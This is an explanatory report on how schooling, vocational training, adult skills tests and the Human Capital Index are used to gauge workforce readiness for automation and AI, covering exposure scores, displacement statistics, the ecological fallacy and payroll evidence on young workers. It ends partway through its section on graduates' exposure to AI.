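# Education, Vocational Training and the Human Capital Index as Measures of Workforce Readiness for Automation

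## What it means for a workforce to be ready for automation

Workforce readiness for automation is the ability of a country's workers and institutions to adapt when machines or software, including AI, take over tasks that people used to do. No statistical office measures it directly. Governments, development banks and researchers infer it from figures collected for other purposes: years of schooling, enrolment in vocational programmes, the labour-force status of people with advanced education (completed tertiary study, from short programmes to doctorates) and the Human Capital Index, a World Bank score that combines health and schooling. All of these measure human capital, which is the health, knowledge, skills and experience that make a person productive.

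People who use education, training and Human Capital Index figures to measure readiness expect countries with high scores to suffer less harm from automation than countries with low ones. Less harm could mean that fewer people lose their jobs, or that just as many lose them but find new ones faster. Schooling might help workers recover without preventing job loss, so readiness is worth splitting into how exposed jobs are to the technology, how fast employers adopt it, and how well workers recover if they lose their jobs.

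### Exposure, adoption and recovery

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that current technology could do or greatly speed up. The most cited estimates come from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), a team led from OpenAI, who assessed the tasks listed in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They counted a task as exposed if access to a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) would cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. By this measure, 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% have at least half, according to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review of how policy analysts have used the estimates.

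Exposure scores do not forecast job loss. If a lawyer can draft a contract in half the time, her firm may need fewer lawyers, or it may cut its prices and sell more contracts. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, treat exposure as at best a necessary condition for displacement by AI, never a sufficient one. The scores also vary with the model that assigns them. Lund and colleagues report that when Yin and colleagues had three newer models apply the 2023 rubric, mean exposure diverged 3.6-fold. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix thinking with physical work. An analyst who controls for exposure therefore has to choose whose scores to use, and the choice can matter a good deal.

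Adoption is the actual use of the technology by employers and workers, and measures of it depend heavily on the unit counted. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compared three American surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work, and about 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted AI in some form. These figures are mostly consistent, because nearly all firms are small, but most employees work for large firms, which adopt more. Adoption has since risen. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the Census Bureau's survey up to October 2026 and found that about 41% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, up from about 30% in February, as did 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50.

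Workers in jobs that are more exposed to AI tend to use it more. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, found a strong link between an occupation's exposure and workers' use of generative AI. The link was weaker but remained after the analysis controlled for skills, industry and type of workplace. Several clerical occupations are exceptions, ranking high on exposure but low on use, according to a review by Brookings, the Washington research institute.

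Adoption also does not translate directly into lost jobs. In the Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 66% of users relied on AI only to augment tasks, and 2% of firms had AI-related employment decreases, though these were more common in firms that used AI in more business functions. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment over the previous three years, but on average the executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three. Both papers cover the period up to early 2026, before most of the rise in Willison's chart.

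Recovery concerns people who have already lost a job. Workers are displaced when their employer closes, cuts staff or abolishes their position, but not when they resign or are dismissed for poor work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that 7.4 million Americans were displaced between January 2023 and December 2025. Of these, 3.3 million had held their job for at least three years. In January 2026, 66.1% of that group were working again, 18.3% were unemployed and the rest had left the labour force. The survey sorts displacements into closures or moves, insufficient work and abolished positions, with no category for automation.

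The *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), a monthly count from an American outplacement firm, lists 75,321 announced job cuts for November 2026. These are plans, and a company may carry out fewer cuts than it announced or reach the total partly by leaving vacancies unfilled.

Displacement loss is harder to measure than reemployment. It is the earnings or employment that a displaced worker loses compared with similar workers who kept their jobs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 49% of long-tenured workers who went from one full-time job to another were earning at least as much as before, down from about 62% two years earlier. A worker who earned $50,000 in 2023, lost that job, and earns $50,000 in 2026 would count among the 49%. If her former colleagues' pay has risen to $55,000, she has a displacement loss of $5,000 a year, which the survey cannot measure because it has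 no comparison group.

### Expected loss

The parts combine in a short formula. For any group of workers over a stated period,

expected loss per worker = p × L

where p is the probability of displacement and L is the average displacement loss among those whom it hits. Exposure and adoption act mostly on p. Skills act mostly on L, as do savings, age and the number of suitable jobs nearby, which some researchers combine into scores of "adaptive capacity". Education is awkward because it plausibly acts on both, and not necessarily in the same direction.

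Here is an invented example. L is the total loss over the years after displacement, as a percentage of one year's previous pay.

| Invented figures | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of displacement over five years (p) | 12% | 5% |
| Loss if displaced, in % of a year's pay (L) | 60% | 100% |
| Expected loss per worker (p × L) | 7.2% | 5.0% |

Displaced graduates recover much better than displaced non-graduates, losing 60% of a year's pay rather than all of it. Yet the average graduate faces the larger expected loss, because the technology in this example reaches graduate jobs first. Graduates' higher risk of displacement outweighs their better recovery once it exceeds 100/60, or about 1.7, times the risk for non-graduates, and in the table it is 2.4 times.

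If those rates applied in every country, the expected loss per worker would be 5.9% of a year's pay in a country where 40% of workers are graduates, and 5.4% in one where 20% are. The country with more graduates would have the larger expected loss even though it would score higher on most readiness measures.

The terms of the formula are not independent, because a displaced worker's prospects depend on how many others nearby are looking for work at the same time. Manning and Aguirre cite evidence that losses are larger in regions where employment is growing slowly, so a shock big enough to raise p may well raise L too. The formula also covers only people who already had a job. Brookings describes payroll data in which employment fell more for young workers in occupations with high AI exposure. Some of that decline may come from reduced hiring, and none of these statistics count a graduate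 who never gets a first job as displaced.

### The readiness argument

To get from "this country has a high score" to "this country's workers will cope with automation", one needs four premises.

1. The indicator measures skills that today's workers hold.
2. Those skills help a displaced worker move to other work.
3. What holds between individuals holds between countries: if better-educated people recover better, so do better-educated countries.
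4. The indicator does not itself rise with exposure, or else the analyst accounts for exposure separately.

People rarely write this argument out, and some of its premises seem obvious until one tries to check them. One example is the claim about today's workers. School enrolment and test scores describe children, while many of the people at risk of displacement left school decades ago. A country that built good schools in the past ten years can have an excellent score even though most of its workers never attended them.

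Premise 2 is a claim about L, and whether it holds is an open empirical question. Manning and Aguirre call the findings on education and displacement costs mixed. Educated workers lose less in some studies but more in others, possibly because more of their skill was tied to the firm they had to leave.

Premise 4 is about p, which could safely be ignored if automation threatened the educated and the uneducated equally. But Manning and Aguirre report that across studies of AI exposure, the most exposed occupations are consistently higher-income ones that require post-secondary education. An indicator that rises with the number of graduates may therefore also rise with the number of exposed workers, as in the invented table above, where premises 1 and 2 hold but the conclusion is still wrong.

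### From individuals to countries

Displaced workers will not necessarily find jobs faster in a country with more graduates, even if graduates find new jobs faster than non-graduates. Premise 3 may therefore not hold, although it sounds more like common sense than the other premises. In another invented example, three countries each have 100 displaced workers, and we count how many have work again a year later.

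| | Graduates among the displaced | Graduates with work again | Non-graduates with work again | All displaced with work again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20 | 90% | 80% | 82% |
| Country B | 40 | 80% | 70% | 74% |
| Country C | 60 | 70% | 60% | 66% |

Within every country, the re-employment rate is ten percentage points higher for graduates than for non-graduates. When all 300 people are pooled, 77% of graduates have work again, against 72% of non-graduates. But if we compare only the countries, those with more education have lower re-employment, and the correlation is exactly −1. Something about country C, perhaps a recession or layoffs in towns with a single large employer, makes it hard for anyone to find work there and outweighs the benefit of having more graduates.

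*Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research*, a guide for health researchers, defines the atomistic fallacy as drawing conclusions about groups from an association between individuals, and the ecological fallacy as drawing conclusions about individuals from an association between groups. Arguments about workforce readiness are open to both. Ranking countries on the basis of studies of displaced workers risks the atomistic fallacy, while telling a worker that her prospects are good because her country ranks highly risks the ecological fallacy. Teaching material on ReStore, a British archive of research-methods courses, gives the related example of a study that explains unemployment by people's qualifications but takes no account of the local labour market.

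The classic real example is Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which correlated foreign birth with illiteracy in the 1930 US census. Among individuals the correlation was +0.118, so immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate. Across states it was −0.526, so states with a larger share of immigrants generally had less illiteracy. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native population was more literate. (A later correction to the state data changed the figure to −0.46.) Robinson explained that a state's percentages are only the row and column totals of a table, and many different sets of numbers inside the table produce the same totals. Likewise, if we know only that 60% of country C's displaced workers are graduates and that 66% of its displaced workers have jobs again, we cannot tell whether the graduates are the ones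 with the jobs.

Reversals like this still turn up in published cross-country work. In *Mind the level*, Kuppens and Pollet (2014) reanalysed a study that found people in richer nations report less meaning in life. When they added individual income to the model, richer people reported slightly more meaning.

Country-level relationships can still be informative. An educated workforce might attract employers who then hire graduates and non-graduates alike, and that benefit would show up only in comparisons between countries. But this is a separate claim, and testing it requires country-level data.

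### What a fair test requires

The predictive validity of a readiness measure is how well it forecasts the outcome people use it to judge. The measure must be taken before that outcome, which rules out much of the evidence people offer. When jobs are scarce, for example, young people often stay in education longer, so if enrolment and unemployment are correlated in the same year, either could be causing the other. Researchers also have to date the automation shock correctly. Brookings cites work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings fell more in AI-exposed occupations, but that the decline began in 2022, before the public release of ChatGPT, and matched the rise in interest rates better.

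A test also needs a defined outcome, because a measure may forecast the displacement rate but fail to forecast the share of displaced workers with new jobs or their earnings after five years. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tested exposure scores against unemployment records by occupation from every US state's unemployment insurance office for 2010 through 2020. No individual score predicted unemployment rates, unemployment risk or job separations, even though governments and companies were already using such scores, but a combination of several scores did have predictive power. Lund and colleagues report that adding this combination to education, skills and region raises the explained variation in unemployment risk by 18 percentage points, to 75.5%. That leaves about 57 points for education, skills and region together, so measures of this kind do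 carry information about risk within one country. Premise 3 concerns whether they also do so between countries.

A comparison group is harder to find for countries than for individuals. Workers who lost their jobs can be compared with similar workers who kept theirs, but a country has to be compared with other countries that had different scores when they faced a comparable shock.

Any test between countries should also control for national income. Rich countries have longer schooling, but they also tend to have better unemployment insurance and a wider range of employers, either of which could help a displaced worker whatever her education. If a readiness score no longer predicts recovery once the regression includes GDP per head, it adds no information beyond GDP. The test should control for geography too, because neighbouring countries share much of their history and are not independent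 data points. When Kuppens and Pollet added world regions to a published model of environmental performance that already controlled for GDP, the effect of a country's age fell by 54% and was no longer statistically significant.

Even a carefully designed study may cover too few countries to detect an effect. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, compared an OECD index of AI hiring with employment figures for 24 to 27 European countries. An index one standard deviation higher was associated with employment growth about half a percentage point lower, which looks like displacement. But most of the association came from two or three countries, and in the data that run to 2025 it disappeared once the analysis left out a 2021 break in the employment survey. The index is also a ratio of AI hiring to all hiring, so it rises when other hiring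 collapses, whatever the cause. Bertamini and colleagues calculated that the smallest effect such a design could reliably detect was 1.8 to 4.5 times the effect they had estimated. With so little statistical power, finding no relationship between an index and job loss would not be evidence that none exists.

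## Years of schooling and tested skills

Most measures of readiness start from schooling, because nearly every country counts its pupils and asks adults in a census how much education they have. Statisticians use these data to calculate mean years of schooling and attainment for adults, and expected years of schooling for children.

Mean years of schooling is the average number of years of education that adults, usually those aged 25 and over, have completed. Statisticians normally calculate it from the highest level each person completed, crediting everyone with the official length of that level. For example, if 30% of a country's adults have only six years of primary school, 50% finished secondary school after 12 years and 20% have a degree after 16, the mean is 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 12 + 0.2 × 16 = 11 years.

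Attainment is the share of an age group that has completed a given level of education. In the same country, 20% of adults have tertiary attainment. Analysts often report attainment for people aged 25 to 64, or for those aged 25 to 34 to show the recent output of schools and universities.

Expected years of schooling is the number of years a child would spend in school if today's enrolment rates never changed. The World Bank adds up the enrolment rates at each age from 4 to 17, so the maximum is 14 (Liu, *Mind the Learning Gap*). If 90% of children are in school at ten of those ages and 75% at the other four, a child can expect 10 × 0.90 + 4 × 0.75 = 12 years. That is close to the mean of 11 above, but the two figures describe groups with hardly anyone in common. Benhabib and Spiegel (1994), in *The role of human capital in economic development*, pointed out that enrolment at best measures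 investment in human capital, not the stock that workers already hold.

### Why schooling should help people adapt

The usual argument that schooling helps with new technology comes from Nelson and Phelps (1966), *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. Growth theory at the time assumed that education makes a person better at a fixed job. Nelson and Phelps instead ranked jobs by how much adaptation they require. They put running a power saw and diagnosing a fault in a car near the bottom because the knowledge involved changes little over time. They argued that education probably matters most where people have to follow new developments and judge which ones are worth adopting.

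Their model has two levels of technology. T is the best technology available, which improves at a constant rate λ, and A is the technology in use. A catches up with T at a speed that depends on education, h:

dA/dt = Φ(h) × (T − A)

Φ(h) is zero without education and rises with it. If Φ(h) is 4%, each year the country adopts improvements equal to 4% of the gap between what it uses and what it could use.

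In the long run A grows at the rate λ, however educated the country is. If A grew faster than that, the gap would narrow and adoption would slow down again. Education determines how far behind the country stays. Setting the growth rate of A equal to λ gives the permanent gap:

(T − A) / A = λ / Φ(h)

With invented numbers, the technology in use settles at these shares of the best available:

| | Best technology improves 2% a year | Best technology improves 4% a year |
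|---|---|---|
| Less educated country (Φ = 4%) | 67% | 50% |
| More educated country (Φ = 8%) | 80% | 67% |

The more educated country's technology is 20% better in the slow case and 33% better in the fast one. If the best technology stopped improving, both countries would eventually reach 100% of its level, and the extra education would bring no further gain. The model therefore predicts that education is worth more when technology improves quickly, as people who worry about automation expect it to.

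The Nelson and Phelps model gives weaker support for using education to measure readiness for automation than it may seem to. In the model, education matters for the people who decide whether to introduce a new technique, such as managers and farmers, while national averages cover everyone. The model also takes the amount of labour as given and assumes that better technology has the same effect as adding workers, so nobody loses a job. If anything, it implies that a better-educated country installs new machines sooner, which could make workers more likely to be displaced.

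Theodore Schultz's argument applies more directly to workers whose own tasks are changing. In *Value of the ability to deal with disequilibria*, Schultz (1974) proposed that schooling helps people respond when modernisation upsets an existing economic balance. In a disequilibrium, people could gain by using their time or money differently because something around them has changed. For example, a bookkeeper whose software starts to process invoices by itself may be very good at invoices, but she now needs to notice that her clients would pay for tax advice and start offering it. Bowman (1993), in *The Economics of Education in a World Of Change*, distinguishes this "allocative" ability from "worker" ability, and reports that research in the United States and India had linked allocative ability to higher levels of schooling.

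According to Bowman, Schultz's later work concentrated on small entrepreneurs, who can reallocate their own resources as soon as they see an opportunity. An employee who has just lost her job may see the opportunity just as well but still need someone to hire her.

### Evidence from farms

Farms are a convenient place to test these ideas because the person who went to school often decides whether to buy new seed. In *Human Capital*, a review of research on education and agriculture, Huffman (1999) found that schooling predicts adoption when a technology is new and widely profitable, but generally no longer does once the technology has been available for several years.

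One study in the review, by Wozniak, compared the use of a newer and an older technology in a 1976 sample of Iowa cattle farmers. Rumensin, a feed additive, had been on the market for about a year, and growth-hormone implants had been available for several. Farmers with more schooling were more likely to use Rumensin but no more likely to use the implants. This fits Nelson and Phelps's view that less educated farmers sensibly wait until their neighbours have tried something. However, Wozniak later found that education raised adoption of both technologies.

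Adopting a new technique can also be a mistake. Reduced tillage, which means preparing a field without the usual plough, saves time and soil but is not profitable on all land. Rahm and Huffman found that schooling did not make Iowa farmers more likely to adopt it. But better-schooled farmers' decisions about whether to adopt it were closer to what a statistical model predicted for farms like theirs. This is arguably better evidence for Schultz's idea of allocative ability than a high adoption rate would have been.

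The amount of schooling that helps varies with the technology. In India, households with at least one adult who had finished primary school were more likely to have tried high-yielding seeds by 1971, and schooling beyond that level tended to make no further difference. Among California farmers in 1986, college graduates were more likely to use a computer, but those who had left college without a four-year degree were no more likely to use one than those who had never attended. An index that adds up years of schooling counts every year equally.

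These studies can overstate the effect of education. Nelson and Phelps conceded that, in the early farm evidence, prosperous, forward-looking families may have produced children who were both educated and quick to innovate. Huffman, citing Welch's 1970 work, notes that education may work through farmers' choices. If it does, a regression that holds those choices constant can instead miss the effect of education altogether.

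All of this evidence concerns people who adopt technology, and is of little use for understanding people who lose their jobs to it. The closest farm research is on off-farm work. Demand for farmers' labour has fallen in rich countries since the 1950s, and many farmers responded by taking a second job off the farm. In every published study from the United States, Canada and Israel that Huffman reviewed, farmers with more schooling were more likely to do so. However, they kept their farms and could choose when to look for other work, unlike someone whose factory has closed.

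Huffman also describes research by Huang and Orazem on 306 rural counties in the American South and Midwest between 1950 and 1990. Counties with more schooling at the start of a decade lost population faster during it. If schooling helped residents leave for better-paid work, the benefit would have appeared in the statistics of the places they moved to, not in those of the counties that educated them.

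### Evidence from countries

Comparisons between countries give different answers depending on whether they use growth in schooling or its level. Benhabib and Spiegel examined 78 countries from 1965 to 1985 and found no significant relationship between growth in the schooling of the labour force and growth in income per head. The estimated effect was usually slightly negative. The result did not change when they left out some African countries, where schooling had started so low that a modest improvement counted as very fast growth, or when they used literacy or another set of schooling estimates.

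They then tried a version of the Nelson–Phelps model, in which the level of schooling affects productivity growth through both domestic innovation and catching up with the leading country. This time human capital had a positive effect, though not always a statistically significant one. The schooling figures were rough, because their main source had data on the education of the labour force for only 42 countries and extrapolated to the others from past enrolment.

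Researchers still disagree about whether poorly educated countries catch up at all. In the original equation, a country adopts the best technology faster the further it falls behind, so any country with some education eventually keeps pace. Benhabib (2003), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, allowed for the possibility that a country with too little human capital keeps losing ground to the leader, and found support for this in data for 1960 to 1995. Di Liberto, Pigliaru and Chelucci studied 76 countries up to 2003 and concluded that even very low levels of human capital allow some convergence, though most of the countries were not catching up with the United States.

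Both sides agree that education helps countries adopt technology. The outcome they measure is productivity, which can rise even when the workers whom machines replaced do badly. Their evidence on readiness therefore supports claims about how quickly a country will automate, but not about how much displaced workers will lose.

### Learning-adjusted years of schooling

Children learn much more from a year of school in some countries than in others. Learning-adjusted years of schooling are an attempt to correct for this by scaling down expected years where pupils' test scores fall short of a benchmark:

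learning-adjusted years = expected years × (average test score / 625)

The World Bank chose a score of 625 on the scale of TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, to represent a complete, high-quality education. The method assumes that pupils who score 400 have learned 400/625, or 64%, as much per year of school as pupils who score 625. A country with twelve expected years of school and a score of 400 would therefore have 12 × 0.64 = 7.7 learning-adjusted years. A country with only ten expected years but a score of 520 would have 8.3. Liu gives Chad's 2018 figures as 4.95 expected years and a score of 333, which make 2.6 learning-adjusted years.

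The formula also implies how large a gain in test scores is equivalent to an extra year of schooling. In the country with 12 years and a score of 400, keeping every child in school for one more year would add 0.64 learning-adjusted years, as would raising the average score by 33 points.

This arithmetic is valid only if a score of zero means no learning, but the zero on such scales is a convention. If the test's designers had set every score 100 points lower, including the benchmark, the ratio would be 300/525 and the same children would have 6.9 years instead of 7.7. In a comment on Liu's article, Steve Klees of the University of Maryland called the benchmark arbitrary and saw no basis in productivity for multiplying years by test scores.

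Countries also take different tests. The World Bank puts their results on one scale, known as harmonised test scores or harmonised learning outcomes. It uses results from countries that took two tests to work out how to convert scores on one into scores on the other. This works only if the tests measure much the same thing in similar pupils. Liu objects that PISA, the OECD's school test, covers 15-year-olds, while the older pupils in TIMSS are in eighth grade and about a year younger. TIMSS follows school curricula, but PISA tests more general competencies and tends to use longer texts in its questions. In trials for PISA 2015, pupils who took the test on a computer did worse than those who took it on paper, by up to 0.26 standard deviations, or almost a full year of schooling by the OECD's own conversion.

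Liu also points out that scores reflect private tuition and family background as well as schools. Pupils in Singapore, for example, study about five hours a week more outside school than the OECD average. This is a serious objection if a government uses the score to judge its education policy. It matters less for measuring readiness, because a skill learned from a private tutor is just as useful to an employer.

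Old and missing data are harder to correct for. If a country last took part in an international test ten years ago, its learning-adjusted years combine current enrolment with the test scores of children who may have left school. If it has never taken part, analysts must leave it out or estimate a score from other information, and countries that have never been tested this way may well differ from those that have.

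The World Bank uses learning-adjusted years of schooling in the Human Capital Index, and *Beyond headcount and human capital* (Shin, 2026) describes how the index's 2026 successor also adjusts schooling for learning. The adjustment makes expected years of schooling a better measure of what children learn, but measuring what today's workers can do requires testing adults.

### Tests of adults

The main international test of adults is the Survey of Adult Skills, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs under the name PIAAC. Its second cycle, in 2023, covered people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. It tested literacy, numeracy and, for the first time, adaptive problem solving, which is the ability to reach a goal in a changing situation when no method of solution is immediately available. Each has a scale from 0 to 500. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive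 problem solving among adults in 2023* divides the problem-solving scale into these levels:

| Level | Score | Share of adults, OECD average | Problems that adults at this level can solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Under 176 | 7.7% | Very simple, unchanging problems, usually with a single step |
| 1 | 176–225 | 21.5% | Simple problems with one stated goal and few steps |
| 2 | 226–275 | 38.5% | Problems with several steps, where any changes are obvious and come one at a time |
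| 3 | 276–325 | 27.3% | Problems with several goals or constraints and frequent changes |
| 4 | 326 and over | 5.0% | Poorly defined problems in which unexpected changes may force a complete rethink |

There are reasons to be cautious about using adaptive problem solving as a direct test of readiness for automation. The OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults* (2025) recommends it only as a supplementary indicator, because the test has fewer questions than the others and covers fewer countries. The paper favours numeracy for analysing employment and pay. The problem-solving scores also add little to a ranking of countries, since Finland, Japan, Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands lead on all three scales.

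The OECD's *Adult problem solving skills* reports that adults with better problem-solving scores are more likely to be in the labour force and tend to earn more, even after accounting for other factors. Part of this relationship could run the other way if people keep up their skills by using them at work. The survey tests each person only once, so it cannot establish whether high scorers recover better after losing a job.

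The survey shows that qualifications are an unreliable guide to skills, especially across borders. On average, adults with tertiary education score 33 points higher in literacy than those who stopped after upper secondary school, who in turn score 43 points higher than those who never finished it. But the average for tertiary-educated adults ranges from 249 points in Chile to 314 in Finland, a 65-point gap at the same level of attainment. Finns with only upper secondary education average 288, which is higher than the average for tertiary-educated adults in 19 of the 31 countries and economies.

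Skills also vary widely within each level of education. In the OECD's 2025 analysis, 13% of tertiary-educated adults do not reach Level 2 in literacy, which means they struggle with longer texts that contain some distracting information. Among adults without upper secondary education, 12% reach Level 3 or above, compared with 60% of graduates. Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics average 304 points in numeracy, while other graduates average 285. These tests do not cover specialised knowledge, such as that of a nurse or an electrician, so a qualification can still be valuable to someone with a low score.

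Adults aged 55 to 65 have the lowest average scores in nearly every country, and those aged 25 to 34 generally do best. This gap may reflect differences in schooling as well as ageing, because today's 60-year-olds went to different schools from today's 30-year-olds, and a single round of tests cannot separate the two effects. The cause may not matter much for readiness at first, because an older worker with weak skills has the same difficulty finding a new job either way. It matters for forecasting, because better schools could eventually remove a gap between generations but not one caused by ageing.

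Between the first cycle of the survey, which began in 2012, and the second, literacy fell slightly on average. It fell by 19 points among adults without upper secondary education, 12 points among those who had completed it and 9 points among graduates. Some of the decline within each group may reflect changes in who belongs to it. For example, if five adults score 200, 220, 240, 260 and 280, and only the top two finished upper secondary school, the less educated group averages 220 and the more educated group 270. If the adult who scored 240 had also finished school, with no change in anyone's score, the averages would be 210 and 260, ten points lower in both groups.

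But regrouping cannot explain a fall in the overall average. The OECD reports that adults' literacy and numeracy stagnated or declined in most member countries between 2012 and 2023, while attainment was rising. An analyst who relied on attainment would have concluded that these workforces were becoming better prepared for automation.

The OECD's *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy* (2026) reports that nearly one in three adults has low skills in literacy or numeracy. The share rose significantly in 11 of the 27 countries that took part in both survey cycles, and fell only in Denmark and Finland. In some countries, such as Austria and Singapore, more than a quarter of these adults have low scores in literacy alone, often likely because of a language barrier. Someone who reads fluently in Turkish but poorly in German may be less employable in Vienna, but she needs a language course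 more than another year of general schooling.

### How fast schooling and jobs change

Even a very successful education policy changes the workforce slowly. Among people aged 25 to 34 in OECD countries, the share with tertiary education rose from 27% in 2000 to 48% in 2021, but most people of working age are older than that. Suppose the population aged 25 to 64 consists of 40 age groups of equal size, and the group that enters each year has three more years of schooling than the group that leaves. Average schooling then rises by 3/40 of a year annually, so it takes more than 13 years to rise by one year. Reforms at the start of school take even longer. A child who is four today will turn 25 in 21 years, and it will be 60 years before everyone aged 25 to 64 has been through the reformed system.

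Skills can lose their value much faster than that. In Huffman's model of farm households, human capital depreciates each period through obsolescence or wear. If the rate were 3% a year, a worker who learned nothing new would have 54% of her original human capital left after 20 years, though her years of schooling and attainment would be unchanged.

Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and Careers in STEM*, used online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how employers' skill requirements change. They found that graduates in technology-intensive subjects such as computer science and engineering have an earnings advantage that declines rapidly, and that they leave the fastest-changing occupations as they gain experience. They explain that workers learn new skills on the job while their older skills become obsolete. A country with many engineers may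 therefore have a workforce whose skills need frequent updating, a need that cannot be measured from attainment figures.

People can renew their skills after leaving school, but the OECD found that adults with low literacy or numeracy take part in adult learning at about half the rate of everyone else. This is partly because many of them have jobs that offer neither the time nor the encouragement to train.

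## Workers with advanced education and their exposure to AI

Attainment figures include graduates who have retired or never looked for a job, so counting only graduates in the labour force, those working or looking for work, might better describe a workforce. The World Bank publishes an indicator whose name suggests such a count, but it measures something else.

### A participation rate for graduates

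The World Bank takes its indicator *Labor force with advanced education* from an International Labour Organization database. The full title adds "% of total working-age population with advanced education", so the indicator excludes people without advanced education. It measures the participation rate of graduates, or the share of them who are in the labour force, and does not show how many graduates a country has.

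Two invented countries illustrate the difference:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates' share of the working-age population | 10% | 50% |
| Graduates who are in the labour force (the indicator) | 85% | 75% |
| All working-age people who are in the labour force | 60% | 72% |
| Graduates' share of the labour force | 14% | 52% |

Country A scores ten points higher, although graduates make up a much smaller part of its labour force. To calculate that part from the indicator, one needs two more figures:

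graduates' share of the labour force = g × a / r

where g is graduates' share of the working-age population, a is the indicator and r is the participation rate of the whole population. For country A, this is 10% × 85% / 60%, or about 14%.

Real rankings have the same problem. In IndexMundi's *Labor force with advanced education*, which uses data retrieved in 2019, Solomon Islands comes first with 94.66% and Tanzania second with 94.33%. Few people in either country have a degree, but nearly all who do are working or looking for work. Age may partly explain this. The World Bank's *Labor force participation rate, total* covers everyone aged 15 and over. If the graduate series does the same, retired graduates lower a country's score, and countries that expanded their universities decades ago have more of them.

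Some data sites label the indicator in ways that encourage misreading. Trading Economics' *Labor force with advanced education* labels the correct ratio "percent of total", and IndexMundi's *Fuerza laboral con educación avanzada (% del total)* does much the same in Spanish. A database at the University of Bremen calls the series *Labor force with advanced education/total working-age population*, which is a different fraction. By that measure, country A would score 8.5% and country B 37.5%, reversing their order. The Bremen label would also mean that nearly 95% of working-age Solomon Islanders were graduates in the labour force, an implausible figure that makes the mistake easy to spot.

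The World Bank publishes the indicator separately for women and men, and a low figure for women shows that many educated women are outside the labour force. But the indicator is a poor measure of readiness for automation, even when people read it correctly. Graduates who lose their jobs to software are still in the labour force while they look for new ones, so mass layoffs of graduates would not change the indicator until some of them gave up looking.

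### How exposure came to rise with education

Graduates' share of the labour force is another possible measure of readiness for automation. Whether a higher share means less harm from automation depends partly on how exposed graduates' jobs are, and researchers' view of that exposure has reversed in little more than a decade.

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by whether computer-controlled equipment could do all of their tasks. They trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine job characteristics in O*NET, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation, and applied it to 702 occupations. They estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, and that the risk fell as wages and education rose.

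In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected to estimating risk by occupation, because people with the same job title often do different tasks. Using workers' reports of their own tasks in the Survey of Adult Skills, they estimated that only 9% of jobs across 21 countries were at high risk of automation. The risk was still lower for workers with more education.

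Exposure to AI generally rises with education by measures like the one from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated individual tasks by whether a language model would halve the time they take. In the version that most researchers use, a task counts in full if the model alone would be enough and as half if it would need extra software. If an occupation has 20 equally important tasks, of which six qualify with the model alone and another eight with extra software, its exposure is (6 + 0.5 × 8) / 20, or 50%.

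Part of the reason is that the technology changed. Frey and Osborne treated originality, social skills and dexterity as obstacles to automation, and graduates' jobs tend to need more of the first two. Language models can draft and summarise text and write code, but they cannot do manual work such as carrying plates or laying bricks. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, about 60% of working Americans aged 22 to 27 without a degree are in services, transport, farming, construction, installation or production, compared with about 20% of graduates of the same age. Office and administrative support is an exception, because much of the work is highly exposed and it employs 12% of the young non-graduates and 10% of the graduates.

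Frey and Osborne estimated whether machines could take over a whole occupation, and gave waiters a 94% probability of automation and lawyers less than 4%. Eloundou and colleagues also changed the question, estimating only whether a model could save time on parts of an occupation. Graduates can therefore be highly exposed even if most of the job losses fall on other people. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) project that more than 70% of declining US employment could be in the two lowest-paid fifths of jobs, mainly in office support, retail, sales and transport. Their projection covers other forms of automation and broader economic trends as well as AI.

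Exposure scores also do not distinguish AI that assists workers from AI that replaces them. For example, a junior analyst might ask a model to criticise her draft report, or her manager might ask it to write the report. The task is equally exposed in both cases, but the firm has less need for a junior analyst only in the second. Finding out which has happened more often requires employment data.

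### Young workers in American payroll data

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

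They found no widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10% (89/110 ≈ 0.81). There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

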